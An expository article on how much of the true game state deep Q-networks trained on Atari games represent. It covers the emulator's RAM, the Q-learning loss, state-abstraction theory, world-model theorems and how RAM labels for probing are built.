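# Measuring how much of the game state Atari value-learning agents represent

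## Atari games, deep Q-networks and the question of what they represent

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play a video game from the screen image and changes in the score. For each available action, it estimates the reward that will follow. Researchers at DeepMind introduced the method in 2013 and published its best-known version in 2015, using games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

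The console also suits research into what a network represents, because its working memory holds only 128 bytes and an emulator (a program that imitates the console on a modern computer) gives access to all of them at every frame. Researchers can compare the activity inside the network with the true state of the game, such as the ball's position, the number of lives left and the room the player is in. They want to know how much of that state a network trained only on reward represents, and how much it discards because it doesn't help predict reward.

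### The screen and the memory

In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented the software that most of this work uses. The software, known as ALE, wraps the open-source emulator Stella and turns each game into a learning problem of the same form. The agent sends one of 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. It receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours and a reward, usually the change in score since the last frame. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game.

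A game's program is stored on the cartridge, typically takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes and never changes. The console's 128 bytes of random-access memory (RAM) hold what does change. Bellemare and colleagues write that this memory "must hold the complete internal state of a game", including the locations of objects, timers and health indicators. They add that the RAM, unlike the screen, is Markovian, meaning that its present contents are enough to predict what comes next without any record of the past. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) refine this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, noting that the emulator also has registers and timers, but that the RAM and the joystick input together are enough to infer its next state.

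There are minor exceptions. A few cartridges carried extra memory, and a feature that never changes need not be in RAM. For example, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) note in *JAXtari*, their rewrite of the games for modern hardware, that the RAM does not store the fixed positions of the ladders in the platform game Kangaroo.

A *state variable* is one quantity in the true game state, such as the ball's horizontal position. Its *RAM label* is the value read from the RAM byte known to hold it. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) supplied such labels for 22 games.

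The agent normally receives none of this. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first DQN paper, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) stress that the network cannot see the emulator's internal state and that many different internal states look alike in a single frame. A still picture of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is going.

### Reward, return and Q-values

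A reward $r_t$ arrives at each step $t$, and in most games it is zero most of the time. The quantity the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode at step $T$, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) uses a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, of 0.99 and has the agent choose an action on every fourth frame, or 15 times per second. At that rate, a point about four and a half seconds ahead counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a point 20 seconds ahead counts for about a twentieth. The return therefore mostly reflects points scored in the near future.

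The *Q-value* of an action is the return to expect after taking it. For the best possible play,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The letter $s$ is a trap for the newcomer. It conventionally stands for "state", but for a DQN it means what the network receives from the screen, not the contents of the memory.

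Mnih and colleagues give an example from Pong. While the ball is moving towards the agent's paddle, every action has a Q-value of around 0.7. A moment later, when the paddle has to move up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stays high and the value of "down" falls to −0.9, because moving down now would lose the point. After the hit, when the ball reaches the opponent's edge of the screen, all the actions have high values again, since the point is nearly won whatever the agent does.

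Nobody hands the network the correct Q-values. Training relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action now should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. The loss is the squared violation of that condition. Suppose the agent took action $a$ on input $s$, earned reward $r$ and then received input $s'$. The target for $Q(s,a)$ is

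$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

where $b$ ranges over the possible next actions, and the loss is the average of $(y - Q(s,a))^2$ over a sample of past steps.

$Q_{\text{old}}$ is the target network, an older copy of the network that training refreshes only periodically. Without this copy, each update would also shift its own target. The past steps come from a replay memory that holds the most recent million frames. Training samples them at random so that neighbouring, nearly identical frames do not dominate an update.

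This loss does not include state variables such as the position of the ball. It therefore does not directly reward the network for representing them, or penalise it for representing ones that the Q-values do not need.

### The 2015 network, layer by layer

Before a frame reaches the network, Mnih and colleagues take the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames, because the console draws some objects only on alternate frames. They convert the result to grayscale, shrink it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stack it with the three frames the agent received before it. The table shows how the network turns this stack into Q-values. The counts in its last column follow from the filter sizes.

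| Stage | Operation | Numbers passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Input | four greyscale frames of 84×84 | 28,224 |
| First convolution | 32 filters of 8×8, stride 4 | 20×20×32 = 12,800 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4×4, stride 2 | 9×9×64 = 5,184 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3×3, stride 1 | 7×7×64 = 3,136 |
| Last hidden layer | every unit connects to all 3,136 numbers | 512 |
| Output | one linear unit per action | 4 to 18 |

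A convolutional filter is a small patch of weights that slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position; the stride is the distance between positions. A rectifier sets negative numbers to zero after every layer except the output. The data stay in a coarse grid through the third convolution, so an object on the left of the screen affects the left of the grid. The 512 units of the last hidden layer have no such layout, so any information they retain about position must be in the pattern of their activations.

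The network receives a stack of four frames so that it can detect motion. Because the agent acts on every fourth frame, the stack spans about a fifth of a second, long enough to reveal a ball's direction and speed. Machado and colleagues describe stacking as a way to reduce the hidden part of the problem, but it does not eliminate it. In Pong, for instance, Bellemare and colleagues found that fully predicting the player's own paddle requires the last 18 actions, which the network never receives. If a variable leaves no trace in the four frames, the network can at best estimate it from what usually occurs with it.

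The final step is simple. If $\phi(s)$ denotes the 512 activations of the last hidden layer, then up to a constant

$$Q(s,a) = w(a) \cdot \phi(s)$$

with one list of 512 weights $w(a)$ for each action. Everything that influences the choice of action has to pass through $\phi(s)$ and be readable from there by a weighted sum, which is why so many studies of DQNs examine this layer. (The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional layers and 256 hidden units.)

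### Training conventions that change the return

Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same settings for every game. Each network trained on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. Two of their conventions change the meaning of "return" for these networks.

Deep Q-networks are trained with clipped rewards. Because scores differ widely in scale between games, every positive reward becomes 1 and every negative reward becomes −1. This allows a single learning rate for all the games, but it removes the difference between large and small rewards. The network's Q-values therefore estimate a discounted count of scoring events, minus losses, rather than points.

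The other concerns the loss of a life, which ends the training episode in games with several lives even though the game goes on. At the last step of an episode, the target in the loss is the reward alone, with no estimate of later rewards, so the network learns to treat whatever follows a death as worth nothing. Machado and colleagues advised against this practice in 2017, partly because it gives the agent game-specific information and partly because its benefit was in doubt. They also recommended "sticky actions", under which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one, because the original ALE was fully deterministic and an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) follows this newer protocol, with sticky actions and no information about lives. A network from 2015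 and one trained under the newer rules therefore learn to predict different returns from the same game, and there is no reason to expect them to represent exactly the same variables.

### Two extreme answers

If a DQN rebuilt the whole game state, it would work out positions, speeds, lives and score from the pixels, then compute the Q-values from those. In that case, a researcher could recover every variable visible in the four frames from the 512 units of the last hidden layer.

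If the network kept only the information that separates high from low return, two screens with the same Q-values would produce the same activations, however different they looked. At the moment in Pong when every action is worth about 0.7, the 512 units would encode little more than that value, and they would not encode the ball's position.

The network's inventors leaned towards the latter view. Mnih et al. (2013) expected training on raw pixels to yield features "directly relevant to discriminating action-values", and Mnih et al. (2015) wrote that reward shapes the representation towards features "that facilitate value estimation". *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* (2025) goes a little further, arguing that a DQN may give very similar activations to different states without much harm to its play, because the output weights adjust to whatever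 the hidden layer provides. These arguments are based on how training works, not on measurements of how much of the state a trained network represents.

In an early experiment, *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (Sygnowski and Michalewski, 2016) removed the need to interpret images by training deep Q-networks directly on the console's 128 bytes of RAM. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its air runs out, the larger RAM network reached a best score of 2,680, against 1,808 for a comparable network trained on the screen. Yet Sygnowski and Michalewski concluded that the RAM agents were "unaware" of the counters for oxygen and rescued divers, even though the agents received the console's entire memory as input. This conclusion describes how the agents played. The paper did not test whether the hidden layers encoded the counters, which could be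 present in a network without affecting its choices.

Whether a variable is *decodable* is a separate question from whether it is *used*. It is decodable if a researcher can predict it from the network's activations on data not used to fit the prediction. It is used if changing how the network encodes it changes the Q-values or the action in the expected way. To test whether a variable is decodable, researchers train a *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression that takes the frozen activations as input and predicts the RAM label. To see which game situations the network represents similarly, they draw a *t-SNE map*, a two-dimensional plot that keeps similar activations close together where possible, as Mnih and colleagues did for Space Invaders in 2015.

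### Why the answer matters

An agent that has learned only cues for value may be less able to cope when its world changes than one that represents that world. Delfosse and colleagues frame the issue as whether agents learn robust causal models or "brittle visual heuristics". They trained agents on 15 standard games, then tested them without further training on modified versions, some of them simplified. Scores mostly fell and rarely improved. Those agents used PPO, a policy-gradient method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and does not learn Q-values, so the result is a reason to investigate the same question in DQNs but does not answer it.

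Theory does not settle the question either. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that takes goals as input and is competent at a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's choices alone. The paper also proves that the choices of agents that are optimal only for immediate outcomes determine nothing useful about the environment's dynamics. Neither result covers a DQN, which looks beyond immediate outcomes but receives no goal as input and learns to maximize a single score.

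Reward and knowledge of the state have tended to go together, loosely, in experiments that measured them separately. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained small policy-gradient agents on artificial tasks whose hidden state is a known function of what the agent has observed. In one hard class of tasks, probes failed to find the state in 86 of 103 cases. Most of those agents also earned little reward, and high reward without the state was rare but did occur. These agents were recurrent networks with a memory, trained on strings of symbols, and it is unclear how far the pattern carries over to a DQN that sees four frames of Pong.

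Newer agents have long outplayed the DQN. In 2015 it exceeded 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented an agent that beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual set. Researchers still use the games. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general vision-language models from earlier that year, but PPO agents, each trained on a single game, still ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible.

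Researchers study the DQN for other reasons. It is small, with about 1.7 million weights, nearly all of them connecting the third convolutional layer to the 512-unit hidden layer. Its architecture and training recipe are public. The emulator also provides true labels for what the network might represent, which are rarely available outside games. Most of the direct evidence about what these agents represent dates from 2015 to 2021, when DQNs and their close variants were still the natural agents to examine.

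## Predicting what a value-trained network needs to keep

The Q-values are computed from the last hidden layer's activations $\phi(s)$ by the linear function $Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot \phi(s) + b_a$, where $b_a$ is a constant for each action. We can make predictions from this equation before training a probe. If two inputs $s_1$ and $s_2$ give the same activations, every action has the same Q-value in both. So if any action's Q-value differs between them, the activations must differ. If all the Q-values agree, the layer may merge the two inputs, that is, give them identical activations.

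This requirement is weaker than it looks. Subtracting one Q-value from the other gives

$$Q(s_1,a) - Q(s_2,a) = w_a \cdot \big(\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_2)\big)$$

so large weights can turn a tiny difference in activations into a large difference in value. The games also offer at most 18 actions, which means that at most 18 independent directions in the 512-dimensional space have any effect on the output. The activations can vary along the remaining 494 without changing a single Q-value. A layer that held nothing except the Q-values themselves, between 4 and 18 numbers, would satisfy the equation.

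These Q-values are the network's own estimates, and they may be wrong. A network that misestimates a position's value can represent that position the same way as others that a better player would distinguish from it.

### What a representation may discard

In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) presented a hierarchy of criteria for deciding which states an agent can safely treat as one. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of an environment: its states and actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of each next state. A state abstraction is a function that maps several of those states to one.

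The finest level of the hierarchy preserves the *model*. In the form that *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives, the abstraction may merge $s_1$ and $s_2$ only if, for every action $a$ and every merged group of states $G$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

The two states must give the same immediate reward and have the same chance of leading to each group. This level can discard only information that never affects reward, such as the background colour.

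An abstraction that preserves $Q^*$ may merge two states whenever $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action. It can also discard the difference between two futures with the same discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point that the agent is certain to win 69 steps from now is worth 0.50. A point that the next instant will settle, with a three-in-four chance of +1 and a one-in-four chance of −1, is also worth 0.50. If no action changes either prospect, a $Q^*$-preserving abstraction may merge the two situations, while a model-preserving one must keep them apart. (Between these levels sits an abstraction that preserves the Q-values of every policy, good or bad.)

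An even coarser abstraction preserves the best action and its value, and can discard whatever affects only the inferior actions. The coarsest preserves only the best action, so it can discard even information about whether the agent is winning.

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman describe a small grid world whose states have four variables: the agent's horizontal and vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action advances the colour, with a penalty that rises with the current colour number, and another advances the counter, with a fixed penalty. Preserving $Q^*$ requires both coordinates and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates, and preserving the best action alone requires only the horizontal position. Changing the colour is never the best action, but the Q-value of doing so depends on the current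 colour. A DQN likewise has an output for every action, including those it would never choose, and it gets data on them because Mnih and colleagues made a tenth of its moves random for most of training. It therefore has to represent some variables that affect only the values of actions it shouldn't take.

Q-learning cannot safely use a state representation much coarser than one that preserves $Q^*$. Walsh and colleagues report that it converges to an optimal policy when merging states preserves $Q^*$. It may fail to converge if merging preserves only the best action and its value, and it can settle on a suboptimal policy if merging preserves only the best action.

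Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, extended the hierarchy to agents that, like a DQN, see only part of the state. They proved that preserving the model implies preserving $Q^*$ but not the reverse. In their classification, an ordinary model-free agent, which learns values without learning to predict what happens next, meets the $Q^*$ condition at its optimum but no finer one. Agents with an extra loss for predicting their own next activations reach the model-preserving level. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, still use these levels, treating preservation of the dynamics as a deliberately strong requirement and value equivalence as a weaker one.

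### Two mirrored positions in Pong

A simplified Pong illustrates the $Q^*$ condition. The paddle can move up, stay or move down, the episode ends when either side scores, and the discount factor is 0.99. In positions A and B, the ball is approaching, and the paddle can reach it only by moving in the right direction immediately. If the agent returns the ball, it wins the point in 30 steps, which is worth $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$. If it misses, it loses the point in 10 steps, which is worth $-0.99^{10} \approx -0.90$. In positions C and D, the ball is already out of the opponent's reach, and the agent will win the point in 12 steps whatever it does.

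| Position | Q(up) | Q(stay) | Q(down) | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ball heading above the paddle | 0.74 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.74 |
| B: mirror image of A, ball heading below | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| C: point already won, ball high on the screen | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| D: point already won, ball low on the screen | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The state value is the Q-value of the best action. A network that outputs only this number can merge A and B without error, since both have a state value of 0.74. A Q-network can't, because "up" has a Q-value of 0.74 in one state and −0.90 in the other. If it did merge them, and both appeared equally often in training, it would minimize squared loss by outputting the average, −0.08, for both "up" and "down", so its outputs wouldn't show which action is better. Each output would be off by 0.82, leaving an error for gradient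 descent to reduce.

A and B are the same problem with the screen flipped and the labels "up" and "down" swapped. Zhang and colleagues treat abstractions that relabel actions in this way as distinct from state abstraction. A DQN has a fixed output for each joystick action, so the symmetry does not justify merging A and B in its last hidden layer.

In C and D, by contrast, the ball is at different heights but no Q-value depends on the difference, so the layer may represent the two identically. The layer therefore has to encode the ball's height only in some frames, and a probe's average score over a whole game will mix these frames with those where the height is optional.

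Two game positions rarely have exactly the same value. A point 13 steps away is worth 0.878 and a point 12 steps away is worth 0.886, so a perfect Q-function would distinguish them. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study merging states that are only approximately equivalent, for example those with close Q-values, because exact merging helps little when no two situations are quite alike. A trained DQN's values are also approximate, and a difference of 0.008 may well be smaller than its errors, so how much information it can discard depends on how accurate it is.

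### Lives that need not count

Many games show the number of lives left on the screen, so the network has access to it. A training convention determines whether the Q-values depend on that number.

In a toy game, each life lasts 120 steps, or eight seconds, and brings rewards with a discounted total of 5. Nothing else in the game depends on the number of lives. If the episode runs to the end of the game, the value at the start of the last life is 5. With two lives left it is $5 + 0.99^{120} \times 5 = 6.50$, and with three it is 6.95. A network trained on these returns has to distinguish the three cases. The 2015 DQN, however, trained with episodes that ended at each lost life. This makes the value 5 in all three cases, so the last hidden layer may discard the number of lives.

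The newer protocol ends the episode only when the game is over, so lives matter again, though perhaps only slightly. If each life in the toy game lasted a minute instead, the factor $0.99^{900}$ would be about 0.0001 and the three values would agree to two decimal places. A network might also use the life counter as an indirect cue to difficulty, because in a game that gets harder as it goes on, a player with one life left is usually at a harder stage.

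### Permission to discard is not pressure to discard

A DQN trained in the 2015 manner may still retain information about lives in its last hidden layer, even though the requirement on $\phi$ allows the layer to discard it. What the layer discards depends on training, and the loss function gives little reason to expect training to remove all the information the layer doesn't need.

For one training example, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to the last hidden layer is

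$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi(s)} = -2\,\delta\, w_a$$

where $\delta$ is the target minus the current Q-value. The gradient always points along the output weights $w_a$. If the number of lives shifts the activations in a direction at right angles to all the output weights, it causes no error and the gradient does not act on it directly. If it does disturb the Q-values, training has to stop the disturbance, but a change in the output weights is enough for that; the activations can go on varying. The 512 units leave plenty of room for such surplus information.

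The network's filters start out random, but random weighted sums of pixels still depend on where things are on the screen. Some of that dependence may survive training. Updates aimed at other variables will change it, because all the variables pass through the same weights, but those updates have no particular tendency to remove it.

A DQN's training targets also change as its policy improves. Early in training the agent plays badly, and two positions that will later have equal Q-values may have different ones under its current policy, or the reverse. The network therefore has to evaluate a long series of policies, which brings it closer to the level of the hierarchy that preserves Q-values for every policy. It can also retain information that was useful at an earlier stage.

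Positions are more necessary in earlier layers than in the last hidden layer. To tell A from B, the network has to compare the ball's height with the paddle's, which it cannot do if an earlier layer has discarded either one. Even if the last hidden layer held only Q-values, the convolutional layers would need whatever those Q-values depend on. The return-only prediction therefore applies most clearly to the last hidden layer and much less to the layers before it.

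A network may have less room for surplus information as training proceeds, because the number of independent directions in which its last hidden layer varies (its feature rank) can fall. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the ideal representation as low-dimensional and insensitive to distractions, because too much information can slow learning. The survey covers six classes of method for pushing networks towards this ideal, but the plain DQN loss includes none of them.

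### Must a competent agent model its world?

The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues does not apply to a DQN, although it seems to count against the return-only hypothesis. The theorem's conditions and proof show why it does not apply.

A goal, in the theorem, is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. The environment must be finite, with fixed transition probabilities and every state reachable from every other, and the agent must see the whole state. Anyone who can put goals to the agent can then estimate each transition probability $p$ with an error of at most

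$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$, a perfect agent and sequences of 51 sub-goals, the bound is 0.1.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. The experimenter picks a state, an action and a possible outcome, and gives the agent a goal it can meet in one of two ways. Over many repetitions of the action in that state, the outcome must occur either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and the agent's first move commits it to one of these. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so the experimenter can estimate the outcome's probability by raising $k$ until the agent's choice flips.

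Nobody can run this procedure on a DQN trained on Pong, because the DQN has no input for goals and so can't be offered bets. The DQN also doesn't meet the theorem's condition that the agent see the whole state. That matters less since *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that randomize their choices. The extension still requires an agent that accepts goals, and the goals must refer to the true state. Cifuentes notes that if they refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

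Two papers narrow the claim further. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), competence on some goals guarantees a model of only the corresponding transitions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that such theorems treat the agent as a map from known tasks to policies and obtain the model by querying that map at different tasks. A single-game DQN has only one task, so its map has only one entry to query.

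The result closest to a DQN starts from Q-values instead of choices. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, first describe an ambiguity like the one between C and D. In a maze with one goal, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal, so Q-values cannot show which of two equally distant squares an action leads to. Where there are no ties, though, one reward function can be enough. In a finite environment without randomness, each Q-value must equal

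$$Q(s,a) = r(s') + \gamma V(s')$$

for the true next state $s'$, where $r(s')$ is the reward on arrival and $V(s')$ the state value. If only one state fits, the Q-values and the reward function together give away where the action leads. Letcher and colleagues prove that almost every reward function, in the mathematical sense, avoids ties.

In experiments that went further than the proofs, they trained Q-networks to move a simulated two-jointed arm, using only four goals, each a fingertip position. They recovered an accurate model of the arm from the Q-values, including its velocities, although no reward depended directly on velocity. This is some of the best evidence that value learning can capture more of a world than the rewards directly depend on.

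This result does not carry over directly to Atari. Clipped Atari rewards are −1, 0 or 1, and mostly 0, so they are far from a typical reward function, and ties like C and D arise easily. Sticky actions add randomness, and Letcher and colleagues prove that in random environments one reward function is not enough in general, even with the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor. They do not consider partly hidden environments, and their arm agents received angles and velocities as numbers, not pixels.

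Their method also differs from probing. It recovers a model from how the Q-function's outputs vary across all the states fed into it, while a probe reads the activations for one input at a time. Even if every state in a game had its own value, so that a last hidden layer holding only that value would separate all the states, a linear probe could still fail to read the height of the ball from that layer. None of these theorems requires the last hidden layer of a single-game DQN to hold more than its Q-values.

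### Predictions for individual variables

The theory is therefore consistent with both extreme hypotheses, but their predictions differ for particular variables. The table lists these predictions for the last hidden layer. Under "full state", the layer keeps every variable that the four frames reveal, in a form a linear probe can read. Under "return only", it merges all the states that the theory allows it to merge. Even then, a probe can recover part of a variable from the Q-values. In the Pong example, a higher value for "up" than for "down" indicates that the ball is heading above the paddle.

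| Variable | Full state | Return only |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: height of the ball as it nears the agent's paddle | decodable | decodable, at least relative to the paddle |
| Pong: height of the ball once the point is settled | decodable | not decodable; only the time until the point remains |
| Pong: direction and speed of the ball | decodable | decodable where they decide whether the paddle arrives in time |
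| Pong: position of the opponent's paddle | decodable | decodable only as far as it changes the chance of scoring |
| Breakout: an open gap in the wall of bricks | decodable | decodable, since it leads to a run of rewards |
| Breakout: presence of each single brick | decodable | mostly not; many arrangements have nearly the same value |
| Lives left, if each lost life ends the training episode | decodable where shown | not decodable, unless lives go with difficulty |
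| Lives left, if only the end of the game ends the episode | decodable where shown | weakly decodable, best when lives are short |
| Score on the display | decodable | not decodable, unless the score affects later play |
| Enemy types that differ only in the points they bring | decodable | not decodable, because clipping makes the rewards equal |
| Current room, in a game where the agent never scores | decodable | not decodable, because every Q-value should be zero |
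| A hidden timer that leaves no trace in the four frames | not decodable | not decodable |

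## Labelling frames from the emulator's memory

To test predictions like these, a researcher needs the true value of each variable in every frame. The emulator supplies its memory only as 128 unnamed numbers between 0 and 255. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains ALE, still offers the memory in this form.

Unnamed bytes are of limited use. Bellemare and colleagues gave a simple linear learner all 1,024 bits of the memory, and it did not outperform learners that received features of the screen. They concluded that the screen carries structure that is hard to extract from the bits.

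### From bytes to named variables

In March 2019, Ankesh Anand, who was building a benchmark for AI research, asked hobbyists on the AtariAge forum for a list of what each byte means (ankesh, 2019, *ram bits info for atari 2600 games*). They replied that no general list exists because each programmer decided which bytes would keep track of the positions of moving objects. The console has no registers for these positions. Its video chip draws the picture line by line, following the television's electron beam, so the game's program has to count lines to place an object vertically and trigger the chip at the right instant to place it horizontally. Some early games store no horizontal position at all. Combat, for example, starts the tanks at a known point and then only shifts them left or right.

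One hobbyist posted a map of the memory used by the game Warlords. One byte holds the ball's horizontal position, and another holds the first player's vertical position, which runs from 84 at the top to 60 at the bottom. A third stores the ball's vertical direction in one bit and its horizontal direction in the next, but the hobbyist had not yet worked out what half of that byte represents.

Maps like this come from commented disassemblies. A disassembly is a cartridge's machine code translated back into readable instructions, and enthusiasts add notes on what each instruction and byte does. For *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand and colleagues searched these disassemblies and verified the important variables for 22 games. They used these variables to build the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI), a wrapper around the emulator that returns a set of named labels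 with every frame.

Ms. Pac-Man has 17 labels: two coordinates each for the player, the four ghosts and the fruit, plus the number of ghosts, the player's direction, the dots eaten, the score and the lives. Even named labels need some care. The sample output in the code released with *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* gives the fruit's position as (0, 0), presumably because there is no fruit yet. It also gives two lives where the emulator's counter gives three, probably because the byte counts only the lives in reserve.

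| Category | Labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent localisation | 39 | coordinates of whatever the joystick moves |
| Small object localisation | 27 | the ball in Pong, the torpedo in Seaquest |
| Other localisation | 124 | the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, the ice floes in Frostbite |
| Score, clock, lives and display | 49 | the score, the oxygen meter in Seaquest |
| Miscellaneous | 70 | the room number in Montezuma's Revenge, the pins in Bowling |

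Anand and colleagues mention six categories but list these five. They report 308 labels in total, but the categories add up to 309 because the Asteroids entries sum to 42 and they printed 41.

Pong has six labels: the height of the agent's paddle, the height of the opponent's paddle, the ball's horizontal and vertical positions, and the two scores. They cover every Pong variable in the predictions above except the ball's direction and speed.

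### Who plays

A data set contains only the states that its player reaches. Anand and colleagues made two data sets for each game, one with a random agent playing and one with a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps. The PPO agent, which uses a policy-gradient method, serves here only to supply frames. It sampled actions from its own probabilities, but at each step it had a one-in-five chance of taking a random action instead, or about three random actions per second at 15 decisions per second.

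The random actions matter because skilled play makes variables correlated. If a good Pong player's paddle always follows the ball, a probe can predict the ball's height from the paddle's, even if the network encodes only the paddle. Occasional random moves weaken that correlation. A fully random player weakens it much more but seldom returns the ball, so its frames contain few rallies.

Training does not guarantee wide coverage either. The PPO agent scored a perfect 21 in Pong and averaged 580 points in Breakout, but it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall or Venture. A reviewer of *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* doubted that either agent would reach enough of the possible states, and suggested using recordings of human play. The reviewer also noted that the draft's labels for Montezuma's Revenge covered only the first room. Anand and colleagues then added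 labels and widened the coverage. The reviewer accepted this, but still expected gaps in games where an ordinary PPO agent makes little progress.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) dealt with this more directly in *OCAtari*, a later labelling tool. Their data set takes 30 per cent of its games from a random agent and 70 per cent from a trained DQN. Where neither agent can reach the later levels, they change the level number in memory so that the agent starts at a later level.

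What a probe of a DQN measures depends on which player generates the frames. If the DQN itself plays, the probe measures what the network represents in situations it trained on. A random player produces many frames that the network has rarely encountered since its early exploration.

### Which labels and frames to keep

A probe can score well on a variable that hardly ever changes by always guessing its commonest value. Anand and colleagues therefore measure how much each label varies by its entropy,

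$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of frames in which the label has the value $v$. They drop any label with an entropy below 0.6. A label that never changes has an entropy of zero. With natural logarithms, a label with two possible values survives only if the rarer one occurs in at least 29 per cent of frames; with logarithms to base 2, the limit is 15 per cent.

This filter removes some variables that rarely change because the states that would change them are hard to reach. The current room in a game where the agent never scores was one of the clearest test cases in the predictions above, but if the player never leaves the first room, the room number is constant and the filter drops it. The filter can also leave a game's two data sets with different labels, so their averages are not strictly comparable.

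Each probe trains on 35,000 frames, with 5,000 more for validation and 10,000 for testing, about 56 minutes of play in total. Anand and colleagues made sure that the training and test sets share no frames, because a probe could memorise a repeated frame.

Removing exact duplicates still leaves near-duplicates. If a researcher shuffled all the frames of a Breakout game and set a fifth aside for testing, almost every test frame would have a neighbour in the training set from a fraction of a second earlier or later, with the same score and nearly the same bricks. A probe could learn to recognise that moment of that game from any detail the network encoded, and predict the score correctly without the network representing scores in general. Splitting by episode is safer, and the released code returns separate episodes for training, validation and testing. The check for duplicates still matters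 because episodes of a deterministic game start the same way.

### Where labels and pictures disagree

Some bytes encode a position differently from its screen coordinates. The University of Stuttgart's *Get RAM state of Montezuma's Revenge*, a code notebook, prints AtariARI's labels for one frame of that game. The player's vertical position is 235 and the key's is 254, although the screen has only 210 rows. The score takes up three labels, with the values 1, 8 and 0. Atari games usually pack two decimal digits into each byte. If this game does too, the three values stand for 10,800 points. With this packing, a byte's value jumps from 9 to 16 when the number it represents goes from 9 to 10.

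Some of these codes, such as a constant offset, do not affect a linear probe, because a classifier treats the values as names and a regression absorbs the offset. Packed digits do distort a regression, because equal changes in the score no longer produce equal changes in the label. The worst case is a position that the game stores across two bytes. In River Raid, for example, Delfosse and colleagues had to reconstruct the positions of objects from an anchor point in a grid and an offset. Neither byte alone gives the position, so a probe may fail to predict one of them even when the network encodes the position well.

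Other labels describe things the network cannot see. Demon Attack and Yars' Revenge keep some objects in memory while those objects are invisible. In Venture, as the reviewer noted, some coordinates have no meaning in certain rooms. Flicker is a milder problem. Enemy shots in Space Invaders, an example from Sygnowski and Michalewski, appear only on every second frame, but the DQN merges successive frames, so the shots still appear in its input.

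AtariARI's standard set-up repeats each action for four frames and keeps the brighter value of each pixel over the last two, but the label describes a single moment, so a moving ball appears in two places and the label can match only one. If a game moves its objects after drawing them, the memory already holds their positions for the next picture. Delfosse and colleagues also found that in many games the picture freezes after an event such as the player's death, and some objects disappear from the picture for a few frames while remaining in memory.

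AtariARI's most important omission is the speed and direction of objects. It has no label for the ball's velocity in Pong, which a DQN can detect from its four frames. Anand and colleagues gave their networks one frame at a time, and no network can detect velocity from a single frame. OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode* computes an object's movement by subtracting its previous position from its current one, according to its documentation. This works while an object moves normally, but when the ball disappears and returns to the centre for a new point, the subtraction gives a large movement that never happened.

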